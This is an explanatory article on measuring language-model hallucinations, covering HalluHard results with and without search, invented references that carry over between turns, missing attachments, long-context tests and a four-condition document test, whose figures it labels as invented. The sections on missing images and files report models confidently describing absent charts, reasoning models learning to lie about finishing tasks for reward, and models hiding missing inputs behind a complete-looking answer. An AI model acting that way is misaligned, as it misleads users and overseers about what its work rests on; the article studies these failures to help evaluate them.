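For law, research and medicine, the team used 100 starting questions per subject and sampled five claims from each answer, or up to 1,500 claims per model and subject. A program searched the web for evidence on each claim in up to five rounds and could open whole web pages and PDFs. A judge model then checked whether the cited work existed as described and whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination.

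One of the team's examples is the claim that SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The claim had a real and correct reference, but it was wrong because SimpleQA's designers required answers that do not change over time. A reader who only checked that the paper exists would have missed the error.

Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge looked for packages, functions and arguments that do not exist, such as a function called "read_jsonl" in the Python library pandas. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained at least one of these, so the programming rates are shares of answers, while the other rates are shares of claims.

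The marking is strict. Under the instructions for legal claims, a reference fails if its year or page number is wrong, and a claim fails if its source only partly supports it. A rate of 30% therefore does not mean that the model invented 30% of its claims outright.

Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from research answers by hand, which took about ten hours. The judge agreed with them on 97% of references but only 87.9% of decisions about content. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content decisions. Differences of a few percentage points between models may therefore come from the marking.

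### Whether search helped

The table gives the hallucination rates of the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search. Both models date from late 2025.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
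| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped both models overall, and helped a great deal in research and medicine. With search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse in law and Opus 4.5 slightly worse in programming, but by a rough calculation both differences could easily be due to chance.

The summary on HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* gives a hallucination rate of about 30% for both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with search. That is right for Opus 4.5, but the paper's average for GPT-5.2 is 38.2%. Neither figure is a good estimate for models released a year later, especially since newer and larger models generally did better in the study.

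Fan and colleagues also report how often references and content failed on the research questions. Subtracting the reference failures from all hallucinated claims leaves the claims that cited a real source correctly but were not supported by it.

| Model | Bad reference | Good reference, unsupported claim | All hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
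| The same with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| The same with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

For GPT-5.2, almost all of the improvement came from better references. Nearly half of its claims still cited a real source that did not support them. This is worse for readers in one respect, because a quick check of the reference would now reassure them. Opus 4.5 halved the share of claims with this problem.

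Part of the difference may come from the sources the models used. Fan and colleagues note that Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model that cites a paper after seeing only its abstract or a search snippet has to fill in the remaining details without a source. So Claude's lower rate doesn't show that it would represent a research paper more accurately than GPT if both could read the full text.

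Other tests give far lower error rates, so some reports on search look contradictory. Fan and colleagues report that the reasoning version of GPT-5 answers 95.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly with search. About 3% of the test's own answers may be wrong, which leaves little room for improvement. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do*, which reproduces a *Nature* report, gives OpenAI's results for long answers about people and places. GPT-5 got 0.8% of claims wrong with browsing and 1.4% without it, compared with 5.1% and 7.9% for OpenAI's older model o3.

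Search reduced errors in these tests too. The error rates are low because the subjects are well documented, whereas *HalluHard* requires detailed claims about specialised sources. Even models that otherwise do well make mistakes in references. The *Nature* report cites a separate test in which GPT-5, without internet access, fabricated or muddled 39% of its citations.

Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* also reports that search tools help. It notes that Google built the benchmark and a Google model came first, though Google keeps some questions private and accepts other companies' models.

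On legal questions, reasoning changed GPT-5.2's hallucination rate more than search did. Without search, the rate was 46.4% with reasoning off and 25.7% at the highest setting, but it was lower at the low setting (28.8%) than at the medium one (33.5%). Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting, so more reasoning does not help every model.

Fan and colleagues also used 350 short questions to test when models abstain. In art and research, models were more likely to guess about real but little-known works than about invented ones. The team attributes this to models having seen enough traces of the real works to make an answer seem possible, but too few to get it right. Earlier evidence showed that models that abstain on invented concepts also tend to abstain on rare ones. Both findings can be true, because a test with invented names may rank models correctly and still underestimate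 how often they guess about obscure subjects, where search matters most.

### Errors that carry over between turns

Earlier answers are part of the context, so a model can use an invented reference from its first answer when writing the next, much as it would use a retrieved document.

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates tended to rise from one turn to the next. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to models building on their own mistakes. They counted how many incorrect references from the first answer each model repeated later. In the research conversations, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166 (20%), GPT-5.2 with reasoning repeated 19 of 152 (13%), and Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%).

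The counts show that errors carry over, but they don't show that this causes most of the increase. The model playing the user had instructions to ask specific questions that built on the conversation, and a third question on a narrow point of law may be harder than the first. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation. Fan and colleagues think this is because the requests narrowed from building something to fixing one function, which left fewer opportunities to make things up.

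A more direct test would be to save the conversation after the first answer and correct the false reference in a second copy. Both copies would then get the same follow-up question. If the model did better in the corrected copy, the false reference probably caused the worse answer in the other, since the question would be equally difficult in both.

Until somebody runs such a test, users who find an invented reference can, as a precaution, start a new conversation and restate the question without it. Telling the model about the error may also work, but the false reference stays in the context.

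### Missing images and files

Sometimes a prompt refers to material that never reaches the model. A user may forget to attach a chart, or the software may fail to load it. The model should then say that the chart is missing.

OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, to test whether models would still answer. *Introducing GPT-5* reports that o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI suggests that reasoning models may learn during training to lie about finishing a task or to be overconfident because doing so can earn rewards, which fits the argument that grading encourages guessing.

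The improvement is large, but both figures come from the company that sells the models, and 9% is still about one answer in eleven. These answers are unsupported even if they happen to be right. A guess about whether sales rose or fell, for instance, has a good chance of being right.

Models that work on long tasks can fail less visibly, by not mentioning obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6.2 models did worse than their predecessor at mentioning such obstacles in some tests. Suppose a model has to total the sales from twelve monthly files and one is missing. If it adds up the other eleven and presents the result as the annual total, the total is wrong and the user has no reason to suspect it, even though the model has not invented any month's sales.

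When a file is missing, a model may describe its contents anyway or leave them out without saying so, and evaluators should count these two failures separately. The notes *Honesty & Hallucinations* list "input hallucination" and "important omissions" as separate items in an automated audit of model behaviour. A developer can easily test for both by removing one attachment from each task in a sample of real tasks and checking whether the final answer mentions that it is missing.

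### Very long contexts

Some models can now take in hundreds of pages at once, so a developer could skip retrieval and supply the whole collection. This avoids the risk that retrieval selects the wrong passage, but the model still has to find the right one in the full text.

Recent models are good at finding information in long texts. AI News' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 to boost professional productivity and agentic work* reports near-perfect accuracy on some versions of a test that requires combining several pieces of information spread over a long text. However, a model that does this well may still fail to notice when the information it needs is missing.

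In August 2026, *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani) tested whether models invent evidence by asking them about a metric that was missing from the target document. The test has 204 questions and three long texts, placed at the beginning, middle and end of the context. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, GPT-5.5 98.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%, so it apparently invented evidence in almost a fifth of cases.

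GPT-5.5's score is surprising because the model nearly always guessed on AA-Omniscience when it lacked the answer. A model's ability to detect that a document lacks a figure is evidently separate from its ability to detect gaps in its own knowledge, so a developer can't use a score from one kind of test to predict the other.

Fable 5 got a perfect score, but Dilmegani labels its run "agentic", which suggests that the model could work in several steps and may have had an advantage over models that answered directly. Even with no errors in 204 independent questions, its true error rate could be as high as about 1.5%. As with questions about invented names, a complete test also needs answerable questions, here about metrics that are in the document.

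Long working sessions can exceed even a large context window, so software often has the model summarise the work so far and continue from the summary. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, each summary can leave out details such as why a fix failed. A model that later needs such a detail may have to guess. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, Astra can instead keep notes that remain available when the context window fills up.

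Notes should reduce this kind of loss, but they could also preserve a mistake. If a model writes down the wrong cause for a bug, it will find that error every time it consults the notes. Developers should therefore test a long session by asking about details from its beginning and about a few that never came up.

### The same questions under four conditions

A developer can test how documents change a model's answers by asking the same questions with no document, the right document, an irrelevant one and a conflicting one. The developer keeps everything else the same, as in the paired tests of prompts, and switches search off to control what the model receives.

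The irrelevant document should resemble what a poor search would return. For a question about the height of the Eiffel Tower, an article about Tokyo Tower is a better choice than a recipe, which a model could easily ignore. Someone has to check that the article doesn't contain the answer. For the conflicting condition, the developer changes only the answer in the relevant document, for example from 330 metres to 310.

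The figures below are invented and show how to read such a test. They are shares of 200 questions.

| Document | Original answer | Altered answer | Another wrong answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 1% | 31% | 30% |
| Right | 92% | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Irrelevant | 33% | 1% | 46% | 20% |
| Conflicting | 12% | 78% | 3% | 7% |

With no document, the model answers 38% of the questions correctly and 32% incorrectly. Providing the right document raises correct answers to 92% and lowers wrong answers to 4%, or eight in all. Those eight are worth reading individually because the document contained the correct information.

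The irrelevant document makes the output worse than no document does. Wrong answers rise from 32% to 47%, and abstentions fall from 30% to 20%. In this example, adding a document makes the model more likely to answer, even when the document is irrelevant. Comparing only the right document with no document would not have revealed this problem.

Whether the last row is a good result depends on the task. If the document is a company's own policy, the model should follow it, and the 12% of answers that ignore it are errors. If the document is a random web page, the 78% is worrying because the model is repeating false information. The developer has to decide which source takes precedence before running the test. Counting how many answers mention the disagreement is also useful, but only for questions the model got right without a document. On the others, it may have had no knowledge that could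 conflict with the document.

These results can also help predict how a complete system will behave. Suppose the real search finds the right document for 85% of questions and an irrelevant one for the rest. The expected share of wrong answers is

0.85 × 4% + 0.15 × 47% = 10.5%

About two-thirds of these errors come from the 15% of questions for which the search failed. If the software could recognise poor matches and give the model no document in those cases, the error rate would fall to 8.2% (0.85 × 4% + 0.15 × 32%). The developer should then check this prediction on real searches, which also return documents that only partly answer the question.

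If the system gives references, each one needs a separate check in all four conditions. A model may give the right height from memory but cite the article about Tokyo Tower. This answer would appear as correct in the table, but a reader who followed the reference would find nothing to support it.
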